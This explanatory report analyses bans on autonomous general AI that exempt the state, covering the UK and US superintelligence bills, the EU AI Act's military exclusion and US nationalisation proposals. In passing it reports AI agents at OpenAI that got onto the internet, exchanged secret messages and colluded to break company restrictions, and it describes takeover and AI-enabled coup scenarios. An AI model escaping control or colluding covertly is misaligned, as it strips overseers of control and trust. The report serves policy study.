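# Government monopoly on autonomous general AI when bans exempt the state

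## What a ban with a government exemption does, and the argument over it

Autonomous general AI is an AI system that can pursue goals with little human direction across most kinds of intellectual work. Some people think nobody should build it. Others would ban companies from building it but let governments go ahead, which carries different dangers. A government exemption is a rule, or a gap in a rule, that lets the state do what a ban forbids others to do. An exempt programme is a project that is lawful only because of such an exemption. The exemption creates a state monopoly, in which only the government and those working for it can lawfully hold the capability within the country's territory.

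Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill in the same week that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A ban with a government exemption is one way for a state to stop private developers from building superintelligence while still trying to build it first.

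Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra in early September 2026, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The news site Common Dreams reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged security lapses in which their programs escaped human control.

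### Where Aguirre draws the line

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre reads AGI as "Autonomous General Intelligence" and bases his proposal on those three properties. An autonomous system carries out multi-step tasks in the real world without much human oversight. A general system handles a broad range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, and an intelligent one performs at the level of a human expert. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is expert but narrow. Aguirre classifies GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert. He argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine all three properties, and in March 2025 he listed no existing system that fully combined them.

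His regulatory scheme is based on the count. It uses safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system's risk stays below a set level, and a cap on computing power.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case, independent audits and national approval |
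| Strong in all three | National authority's approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on risk, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove and other safeguards |
| Above the computing cap | Forbidden until an international agreement lifts the cap | Forbidden on the same terms |

The cap is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a system and 10²⁰ per second for running it. The training cap is ten to a hundred times what Aguirre estimated the leading models of the time had used.

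In the table, Aguirre bans outright only systems above the computing cap, although he writes in the essay that "we must not build AGI" and describes his measures as a prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence. Below the cap, a developer could lawfully build a system strong in all three properties if a national authority approved the plan. Aguirre expects few to try, because he would also make developers of such systems liable for any harm regardless of fault, with personal and sometimes criminal liability for executives.

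He would allow tool AI, which is either narrow or acts only under close human direction, and he wants governments to fund it. To keep it under control, people must stay involved in what the system does and make the key decisions. Any part that acts alone also needs a guarantee on its scope, by which he means a probability of failure and a reason to believe the number. He concedes that the boundary is hard to maintain. Pushing a system hard on one property tends to raise the others, and it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A company might therefore need only a modest modification to turn an excellent lawful tool into an unlawful agent, so a monopoly that depends on this boundary would need constant policing.

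Aguirre wants governments to stop companies and then make agreements with each other "to stop themselves", so he does not propose a government exemption. He argues that at least the United States and China must each decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence. As a precedent, he cites militaries' choice not to raise armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers. He admits that outsiders have a poor record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they badly want. He opposes a "Manhattan project" for AGI, a state-run crash programme, because he thinks it would barely speed up the work, would prompt China to copy it, and would make international limits harder to reach. He would have Washington spend the money on secure, controllable systems instead. He also opposes nationalising the most powerful AI by merging companies with the state, though he grants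 that his own controls on computing look a lot like nationalising computation.

His sample timetable still leaves a period in which no outside body limits a government laboratory. The US executive first asks companies to stop training runs above the cap, then requires companies to register large runs and chip makers to build in controls. The chip-making countries negotiate a treaty and an international agency only after that, with limits that take legal force in each country. Until then, a government laboratory that wanted to build a system strong in all three properties would apply to its own government for approval. Strict liability would not help much either, since it works by deterring executives and shareholders, and a state agency has no shareholders and is often immune from suit. A proposal meant to bind everyone could therefore exempt the state until the treaty takes effect, and might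 continue to do so if the treaty never came.

### Three kinds of ban, and what a monopoly covers

A ban can bind the state, as Aguirre's would once the treaty was in force. It can also expressly exempt the state, as the European Union's AI Act does for military AI, an exemption Aguirre counts among the law's flaws. Or it can leave the state unmentioned. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, says that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligent systems. Whether that includes the Pentagon depends on whether a federal agency legally counts as a "person or entity," and a ban that doesn't mention the government may exempt it by default.

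A government can also get a monopoly without passing a ban. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the US executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. If a government project took enough of these materials and facilities, nobody else might be able to train a frontier model, which would have much the same effect as a ban.

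A law can treat monopolies on developing, possessing and using a system separately. The summary by Sanders and Casar mentions developing and deploying. The bill itself also covers possessing and funding, and it counts deployment inside an organisation as well as outside it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). If only the state may use a system but a contractor (a private company that builds or runs systems for the state) develops it and keeps a copy, the company retains some bargaining power and there is an additional copy that could be stolen. If the state alone develops and holds the system, the company loses that bargaining power. A state could also develop the system itself and license its use to hospitals or firms, which would spread the benefits while the state kept control over whether it runs.

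These divisions may not last. Aguirre warns that once a system exists, especially an expensive one, there will be "enormous pressure to use or deploy it". An exemption for research alone could become an exemption for use without anyone deciding that it should.

A domestic ban also creates a monopoly only at home. Developers can move, as Aguirre notes, and foreign governments can continue their own work. A state with leverage over the chip supply can affect development abroad, because one firm makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips and very few firms make the chips themselves. Sanders and Casar would use export controls to help prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Other countries might see such controls as arms control if the state imposing them also bound itself, but they would see them as an attempt to stay ahead if it exempted its own programme.

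### The two arguments

The case for an exemption is mostly about accident risk, the chance of serious unintended harm, including an AI system escaping its operators' control.

1. Every independent builder is another chance of a serious mistake, so one builder is safer than many.
2. Companies in a commercial race deploy systems before they have tested them properly, and a state without domestic competitors can afford to wait.
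3. A state can protect a trained system from theft better than a company can.
4. Therefore, if only the state may build autonomous general AI, serious accidents become less likely.

Each of the first three premises has support. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that government control could sharply reduce the spread of AI capable of taking over, which would leave fewer opportunities for misuse and for systems that pursue the wrong goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics among the factors that make every other AI risk worse, along with companies' willingness to accept known dangers when profits are at stake. Aguirre thinks any builder would struggle to stop a powerful state from stealing its model, and that private builders would struggle most.

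Premise 1 favours an exemption over an open market because it leaves fewer builders, but by the same reasoning it favours a ban that binds the state over an exemption, because that leaves none. A defender of the exemption therefore has to add that a country which binds itself will lose to one that does not. ControlAI wants superintelligence prohibited, but its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* raises a version of this worry, that a country which alone gave up the precursors of superintelligence would sacrifice scientific and economic gains, and military and diplomatic power with them. But if foreign rivals are the reason for the exempt programme, premise 2 is in difficulty, because the programme is in a race again, this time against other states. The same LessWrong post, *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, lists a more hostile race among the costs of government control.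 Aguirre thinks centralised development could help to hold back a runaway to superintelligence, to the extent that those in charge "do not feel pressure to race each other". An exemption justified by fear of China does not meet that condition, because the fear is itself a pressure to race.

The argument against an exemption is that it could lead to power concentration, in which control shifts to so few people that courts, elections, legislatures or rivals can no longer check them.

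1. What limits a government today is partly that others hold comparable means, and partly that its own staff can refuse orders or expose them.
2. Sole possession of autonomous general AI removes the domestic rivals with comparable means.
3. Autonomous general AI can do the work of the staff, so the government no longer needs the people who might refuse.
4. Therefore an exemption leaves whoever controls the programme with fewer limits than governments face now.

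Bengio (2024), in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, warns of extreme concentrations of economic, political or military power if no counteracting power prevents one system from gaining a decisive advantage. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names government centralisation as one thing that could widen the gap between the leading project and the rest. It also claims that the leader could pull away much faster once AI surpasses human experts at AI research. There are early signs that AI is speeding up AI research, though not that a leader is pulling away as a result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason.

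*Liberty by Design* describes employees and soldiers as implicit guardrails. Institutions often avoid illegal acts because someone might refuse or tell the press, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under a direct order. A fully automated institution has no such people. A government with a nuclear arsenal still needs many people to run its ministries and police its cities, which weakens the argument that states already monopolize terrible weapons without becoming tyrannies. With obedient AI doing the work of officials and police, a leader who lawfully holds office would need fewer accomplices to seize unlawful power in a self-coup.

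But premise 3 is a weaker argument against exemptions than it first appears, because a government that bought its AI from five competing companies could automate its staff just as thoroughly. The monopoly adds premise 2 and removes suppliers who might refuse. An open market concentrates power too. Aguirre fears that a few companies could become more powerful than nation states, and Sanders, in a post that Axios quoted, objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Unlike those companies, a government faces elections, as long as it continues to hold them.

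The two arguments also depend on opposite assumptions about whether the system does what its operators want. Accidents are most likely when it does not, while the power argument is strongest when it does. Aguirre leans towards the first possibility. He expects AGI to absorb power rather than grant it, so an official who hoped to rule with it would lose control along with everybody else. If he is wrong and the exempt programme learns to make its systems reliably obedient, accidents become less likely but the power problem grows. A government that reported such success would not settle the dispute, because it would give its citizens a new reason to ask who controls the systems.

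### Five questions to ask of any exemption

The labels "public" and "private" settle little of this, and five questions get further.

1. **Whom does the rule bind?** The answer has to cover the military and the intelligence agencies as well as companies, and it may differ for development, possession and use.
2. **Who builds the system?** A state that relies on a contractor has a monopoly in law but may depend on the company in practice.
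3. **Who can inspect it?** An independent overseer is a body that can inspect an exempt programme and does not answer to those who run it. Among other things it would have to look for a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group over its lawful principals.
4. **Who can refuse?** Engineers, soldiers, suppliers, judges and legislators are all candidates. A right to refuse counts for little if the programme can carry on without the person refusing.
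5. **What happened, or would happen?** Past state monopolies left a record of accidents and abuses, though an incomplete one where the state kept the files. For an AI programme that does not yet exist there are only forecasts and analogies.

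## Three legal texts and whether they bind the state

British and American courts presume that general words in a statute do not cover the state, so a ban that doesn't mention the government might not bind it. The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill expressly binds the Crown, which here means the executive government and its servants. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Sanders and Casar bill, applies its prohibition to any "person". The European Union's AI Act, the only one of the three in force, regulates AI without banning autonomous general AI, and expressly excludes military and national security uses.

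### Why silence can exempt the state

In British law, an Act binds the Crown only through express words or by necessary implication. Paul Black, a prisoner with health problems that tobacco smoke made worse, wanted the smoking ban in the Health Act 2006 enforced at his state prison. He sought confidential access for prisoners to the phone line on which the public reports breaches. In *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that the ban did not bind the Crown and so did not apply in state prisons. Lady Hale wrote that an Act does not bind the Crown by necessary implication merely because it serves the public good, or would do more good if the Crown had to obey it. She also pointed out that another part of the same Act, on controlled drugs, expressly binds the Crown, which suggested that Parliament had left the Crown out of the smoking ban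 on purpose.

American courts similarly presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Postal Service had asked the Patent Office to cancel a company's patent on a way of processing undeliverable mail, using a procedure that Congress had opened to a "person". The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a federal agency is not a "person" who can use that procedure. Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion drew on the Dictionary Act, which defines common terms in federal statutes. The Act's definition of "person" lists individuals, companies and other associations but not the government. The presumption denied the Postal Service a procedure in that case, but it would exempt the government from a ban that applied to any "person".

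Clear enough evidence that Congress meant to bind the government can overcome the presumption. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court held that a law forbidding any "person" to intercept and divulge telephone calls covered federal agents. The Court thought the presumption mainly protects established powers of government and prevents absurd results, such as a speed limit that binds a police car chasing a criminal. A judge deciding whether an AI ban covers the Pentagon might therefore ask whether building new weapons and intelligence systems is an established power of that kind, and the Pentagon would have a good argument that it is.

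Such a case might never reach a judge. The executive's lawyers interpret a statute first, and for a classified programme they do so in secret. In 2010 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the law against Americans killing other Americans abroad did not forbid a planned strike on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda, because the officials would be acting with public authority. The memo became public only in 2014, nearly three years after the strike.

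### What the British bill forbids the Crown to do

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group published its text on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the Commons the next day. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition of superintelligence from the bill before Parliament. It matches the definition in ControlAI's posted draft except that it has "capability" instead of "capabilities", which does not change the meaning. This comparison covers only clause 3, so the two texts could differ elsewhere.

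Part 2 of ControlAI's posted draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* makes it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate it intentionally. Part 3 lets the Home Secretary make suppliers of computing power keep records of their customers, requires AI developers to take precautions against dangerous skills, and bans the automation of AI research. Clauses 11 and 16 apply these Parts to the state with the sentence "This Part binds the Crown." The Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, would therefore face the same prohibitions as a company.

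Those prohibitions extend well beyond superintelligence. Clause 5 lists four "precursor skills":

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money and credit
- developing high-risk technology, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and armed robots

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction. Under clause 7, work designed to materially improve such a skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A GCHQ engineer who trained an AI system to break into foreign networks by itself would probably commit this offence. Clause 7 rules out the defence that the work was meant to do good, and the draft has no separate national security defence.

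A government could therefore object to the bill even if it had no secret superintelligence project to protect. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Ministers are exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

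Sobel wants to bind the state because of the risk of accidents. He told the Commons that neither governments nor companies know how to keep superintelligence under control, and he described such a system as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". If he is right about control, an exemption would give the state nothing it could use, but his bill is harder to justify for a system that the state can control.

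### Whether clause 3 covers an obedient system

Under Clause 3, an AI system counts as superintelligence if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities in their work. These authorities are the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services and the police. The clause does not list Parliament, the courts or the bodies that run elections.

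If the Home Office ran a system that read most private messages, predicted protests and sent officers to arrest the organisers, the system would make the police more effective. On the most natural reading, it would fall outside clause 3, however badly it treated citizens. The precursor skill of manipulation would not cover a system that swayed voters either, because clause 5 excludes persuasion towards opinions and conduct that the right to free expression protects. There are good reasons to protect political speech from a criminal statute, but this exclusion also covers a system the government itself uses to persuade voters.

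There are two arguments on the other side. The first is that Clause 3 depends on what a system can do, whoever gives it orders, and a system able to run a police force might be just as able to defeat one. The second is that the word "displace" might cover a system that entirely took over the work of human officers. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that the system could seriously damage national security, and the ministry running it would reply that it made the country safer.

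The clause works better against a self-coup that meets resistance. If a prime minister gave unlawful orders and the army refused them, a system able to overpower the army would meet the definition even if it obeyed the prime minister perfectly. An earlier amendment from Sobel would have worked less well. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes its definition, which covered systems able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and an obedient system does not escape oversight. Clause 3 has no such condition, but it misses a takeover in which the soldiers and police cooperate and judges, legislators and voters lose power. Adding Parliament, the courts and elections to the clause's list of authorities would close much of this gap.

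### Who would enforce the British ban against the Crown

The penalties, inspections and stop orders are all in Part 4, which has no clause binding the Crown. Lady Hale drew an inference from the same pattern in *Black*. The government's lawyers could argue that Parliament bound the Crown in Parts 2 and 3 but chose not to in Part 4. Their opponents could answer that a prohibition without a penalty is pointless, so Part 4 must bind the Crown by necessary implication.

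That answer is weaker than it sounds, because British statutes often bind the Crown without exposing it to punishment. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, the Crown itself cannot be criminally liable, but the High Court can declare its conduct unlawful and individual Crown servants can be prosecuted. A minister can also keep food inspectors out of particular Crown premises on national security grounds. ControlAI's draft has no equivalent provisions, so a judge would have to work out which remedies remained. A fine would achieve little in any case. The draft sets the maximum at £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, but a ministry has no turnover and would be paying public money back to the Treasury.

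If Part 4 did apply to the Crown, inspectors could enter premises, copy records and test an AI system without its developer watching. But only the Home Secretary can authorise these "challenge inspections", and the Home Secretary is also responsible for MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. If the programme belonged to the Ministry of Defence, the Home Secretary would be deciding whether to inspect a Cabinet colleague's programme. Clause 31 lets the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority, which Parliament might think of as a regulator. The Home Secretary would still decide which functions it had and could go on exercising them too, so the draft provides for no independent overseer of the state.

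The grounds for an inspection also leave out suspicion of operating a superintelligent system, which is an offence under clause 9. The Home Secretary may send inspectors to anyone with monitoring duties under Part 3, or to anyone suspected of developing superintelligence or automating AI research. An agency that obtained a finished system from an ally might therefore break the law without giving grounds for an inspection. Activities carried out wholly abroad are not an offence, so a British agency could probably help to pay for an ally's project as long as it did none of the work at home.

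Whistleblowers would get limited protection. Clause 24 gives them a confidential channel and the protections of the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, but those protections do not currently cover the armed forces or intelligence agency staff. The clause also grants immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, but the offence of building superintelligence is in Part 2. An engineer who exposed a state laboratory's work would have to rely on the reduced liability that clause 23 offers to people who help investigators. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee would see the government's full emergency plans for superintelligence, on confidentiality terms set by the Home Secretary, but would have no right to inspect the government's own AI work.

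The state could also end up holding a banned system lawfully. When a court convicts a developer, clause 17 requires it to hand the developer's models, code and hardware to the Government and then to order their destruction. The court may exempt items that investigators need as evidence. The draft sets no time limit on this exemption and does not name the body that would keep the model. Part 2 doesn't criminalise possession, so holding the model would be legal as long as nobody ran or developed it.

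### The American bill and the word "person"

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026. Their earlier summary said "no person or entity", but according to Reason, the bill's prohibition on systems with precursor traits applies to any "person". Under *Return Mail*, courts would presume that "person" excludes federal agencies unless a definition or the rest of the bill showed that Congress meant to include them.

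Much of the material surrounding the bill suggests that it is aimed at companies. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Roll Call reported that firms would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release. In their summary, Sanders and Casar proposed penalties of up to 20 years in prison for persons and a "corporate death penalty" for entities, which would be hard to impose on the Department of Defense. The sponsors compared these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but American law on nuclear weapons bans only private arsenals, not the government's.

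The evidence they offered is also about companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This is good evidence that a leading company can lose track of its own systems, but it doesn't show that a government laboratory would notice sooner. A secret laboratory would also have fewer outsiders who could spot the problem.

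The sponsors' stated aims, however, suggest that the ban should bind the state. In the same press release, Sanders said he would ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". A Pentagon project to build such a system would defeat that purpose as much as a private one would. A court that accepted this argument could follow *Nardone* and apply the ban to federal officials, who are persons in the ordinary sense.

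The bill's silence on government agencies would also exempt some government laboratories more clearly than others. Contractors run most of the US Energy Department's national laboratories, and the word "person" covers them because they are companies. Unless a court extended the government's exemption to contractors, as courts sometimes do, the government would have an incentive to do the work itself, with its own staff and computers, which would remove an outside party that might refuse. If the bill does cover agencies, its ban on funding would also stop them from paying someone else to build the system. Separate proposals would limit how the US military uses AI, but not how it develops it.

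The definition of superintelligence changed between the summary and the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan, the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An AI system that only equalled human experts would fall outside the main definition. A system that beat them would be covered whether or not it obeyed its operators, so this wording covers a loyal system better than clause 3 of the British draft does.

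Human-level systems would probably fall under a separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", of which Reason counts six. They include:

- the capacity to automate or greatly speed up AI research
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

A system with even one of these traits would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing today, because the sponsors said that current models can hack into computers and automate research. If Reason is right and the word "person" excludes the government, the state monopoly would begin with existing systems, before anyone builds a superintelligence.

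The bill's pause on advanced AI applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a hundredth of the training cap Aguirre proposed. Under the narrow reading of "person", a government laboratory could keep training such systems throughout the pause, while every company would have to stop.

The meaning of "person" also determines whether the department itself could hold a banned system. According to the sponsors' summary, the department's tasks include monitoring frontier systems at every stage and supervising both the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence. Staff could do some of this on a company's premises, but careful testing or a seizure might require the department to hold a copy. If a federal agency is a "person", the ban on possession would forbid that copy unless the bill made an exception. If it isn't, the department could hold the copy,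 and so could the Pentagon. Congress could solve this by applying the ban to every agency but letting the department hold a system for a fixed period, only to test or destroy it. A board of experts would give the department independent scientific advice, but its advisory role would not give it the power to inspect.

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it. Its wording may matter even if it fails, because later bills could reuse it. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against AI systems that design better AI systems, which he thought might win Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. If the skinny bill uses the same prohibition on any "person", it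 will also be unclear whether it binds the government.

### The European Union's express exclusion

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of entity involved. This covers companies as well as states, so a contractor that builds a targeting system solely for an army has no duties under the Act for that system. The exclusion also covers systems located outside the EU if their output is used in the EU only for these purposes, so a ministry could rely on a foreign contractor in the same way. A private company has few national security purposes of its own, so in practice it needs a government customer to benefit.

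Recital 24, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, deals with changes of use. If a police force borrows an army's surveillance system for ordinary law enforcement, even temporarily, the Act applies and the police must make sure the system complies. A supplier that markets one product for both military and civilian purposes must comply from the start. An intelligence agency, however, can take a commercial system, modify it and use it for national security outside the Act. A switch from excluded to ordinary use is hard to detect, because the authorities that enforce the Act have no right under it to inspect an excluded programme. They would often depend on the agency to tell them that the programme's purpose had changed.

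The wording of Article 2(3) could matter for autonomous general AI because it excludes "AI systems", while the Act's exemption for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models". The Act places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, the large models on which many products run. A company that sells such a model to the public keeps those duties even if an army also uses it. It is debatable whether the duties apply to a model built only for an army. Governments would argue that they do not, citing the opening of Article 2(3), which preserves their powers over national security.

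Governments gave two main reasons for the exclusion, both recorded in recital 24. They said the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. They also argued that international law is better suited to military AI, particularly where lethal force is involved. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems. National governments added an exclusion for national security in their 2022 negotiating text, and the final law kept it, although the European Parliament's version had not included it.

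European Digital Rights and other civil society groups objected that a government could revive practices the Act forbids, such as live facial recognition in public places, by calling them national security. Critics also cited *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a measure from EU law. That case concerned orders to private telecoms companies, and the Court accepted that EU law does not cover measures a state carries out directly, without placing duties on companies. The objection is therefore strongest where the exclusion covers contractors, and weaker where a state runs a programme with its own staff.

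The appeal to international law also leaves a gap, because the laws of war govern how armies use force. They barely cover a laboratory losing control of a system during training, which is the accident an exempt programme most needs to prevent. National constitutions, intelligence laws and the European Convention on Human Rights all still apply to excluded programmes, but they were mostly written with human officials in mind.

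The EU, the UK and the US have all signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention does not cover national defence, but it is more demanding than the AI Act on national security. A country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, but only on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions and processes. A government that used a national security system against its parliamentary opposition would breach that condition. However, the convention creates no inspectors to detect a breach, and its members report to a conference of member governments, so the condition gives courts and legislators more a standard to cite than a means of enforcement.

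| Text | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Who may inspect the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (ControlAI's posted draft) | Individuals, companies and the Crown, for the prohibitions in Parts 2 and 3 | The Home Secretary, or a public authority that the Home Secretary designates; the criminal courts | Inspectors whom the Home Secretary authorises, if Part 4 reaches the Crown |
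| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Individuals and companies; federal agencies only if "person" includes them | The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence; the criminal courts | Possibly the department, if its monitoring powers extend to other federal agencies |
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies, except for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | National authorities and the European Commission | National authorities, for policing and other civilian uses; nobody under the Act for excluded purposes |

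## A single national AI project in the United States

If a ban stopped companies from building autonomous general AI but exempted the federal government, the government would still have to decide how to build it. The best-known American proposal is to replace the competing laboratories with a single national project, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Its first prominent supporters proposed it as a way to beat China rather than as part of a ban.

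### From a 2024 essay to a Senate bill

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for a national project in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence, and that the leading laboratories would join it, perhaps as defence contractors. He claimed that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He also thought that being ahead would make the work safer, because a country with a "healthy lead" could use some of that lead for extra safety research at the most dangerous moment (described in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

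In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. It wanted Congress to offer long-term contracts and funding to leading AI and cloud companies. It did not ask Congress to bar others from the same work, so the programme would have funded competing laboratories without necessarily replacing them.

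In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

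The bill itself does not nationalise anything, and it leaves private development legal. Like the Sanders and Casar bill, it applies to a "person", so it would probably not cover a government laboratory. It also applies only to systems for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and a federal laboratory could argue that building one for the government's own use is not commerce. The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories, which would be an obvious home for a national project, so the department that recommended nationalisation might end up running that project.

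By June 2026 the debate had shifted to government stakes in AI companies. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed 50% government ownership, with the power to block decisions that could harm Americans. President Trump was also talking to the companies about a "partnership" that might pay dividends to the public.

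### Public ownership without a ban

In August 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) made a more complete case for public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They doubt that the two companies can make lasting profits, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and free Chinese and open-source rivals are only a few months behind. If the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders would turn the research arms into something like national laboratories, supervised by Congress, and run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. They want these laboratories to concentrate on useful AI and drop the goal of AGI, which they call "fanciful and anti-social". Aschenbrenner's project would aim to build AGI, so the two plans share little beyond a large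 role for the government.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He notes that a senior researcher at Anthropic puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and still works there. Nationalisation would address his objection to oligarchs controlling AI, but it would do less to reduce the risk of extinction, because a public laboratory could lose control of the same system.

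Opponents mostly worry about what a government would do with AI that obeyed it. According to Ma, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned that a "central government AI" could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and make people's benefits depend on approved behaviour. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to partial stakes as well as full ownership. It points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open, and argues that a stake in an AI company would bring similar pressure over its models' output. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* describes AI "aligned with political power" as the great danger.

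The steel plant is good evidence that even a limited stake gives a government real influence. But R Street also describes a federal regulator threatening the licences of privately owned broadcasters over their coverage, so a government can put pressure on private AI companies too. R Street also expects government ownership to slow AI innovation, which someone mainly worried about accidents might count as a benefit.

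| Who | Public ownership | Ban on private work |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A government project, possibly working through contractors | Expected the leading laboratories to join |
| US-China commission | A government-funded programme | No |
| U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 | Asks for options, including nationalisation | No, but developers must take part in testing before release |
| Senator Sanders | Half of AI companies | Yes, for superintelligence and its precursors, in a separate bill |
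| Schneier and Sanders | OpenAI and Anthropic, if the markets reject them | No; other private laboratories could remain |
| Ackerman | "The AI companies" | Not part of his headline demand |
| Sacks, R Street Institute, Competitive Enterprise Institute | Opposed | No |

Senator Sanders is the only person in the table with bills for both public ownership and a ban. If Congress passed both bills, and courts decided that "person" excluded federal agencies, the public would own half of several companies that could no longer build their most advanced systems, while the Pentagon could still build such systems.

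The lack of a ban matters a great deal for everyone else, because a national project that leaves private laboratories in business adds another builder rather than reducing the number.

### Why one project might have fewer accidents

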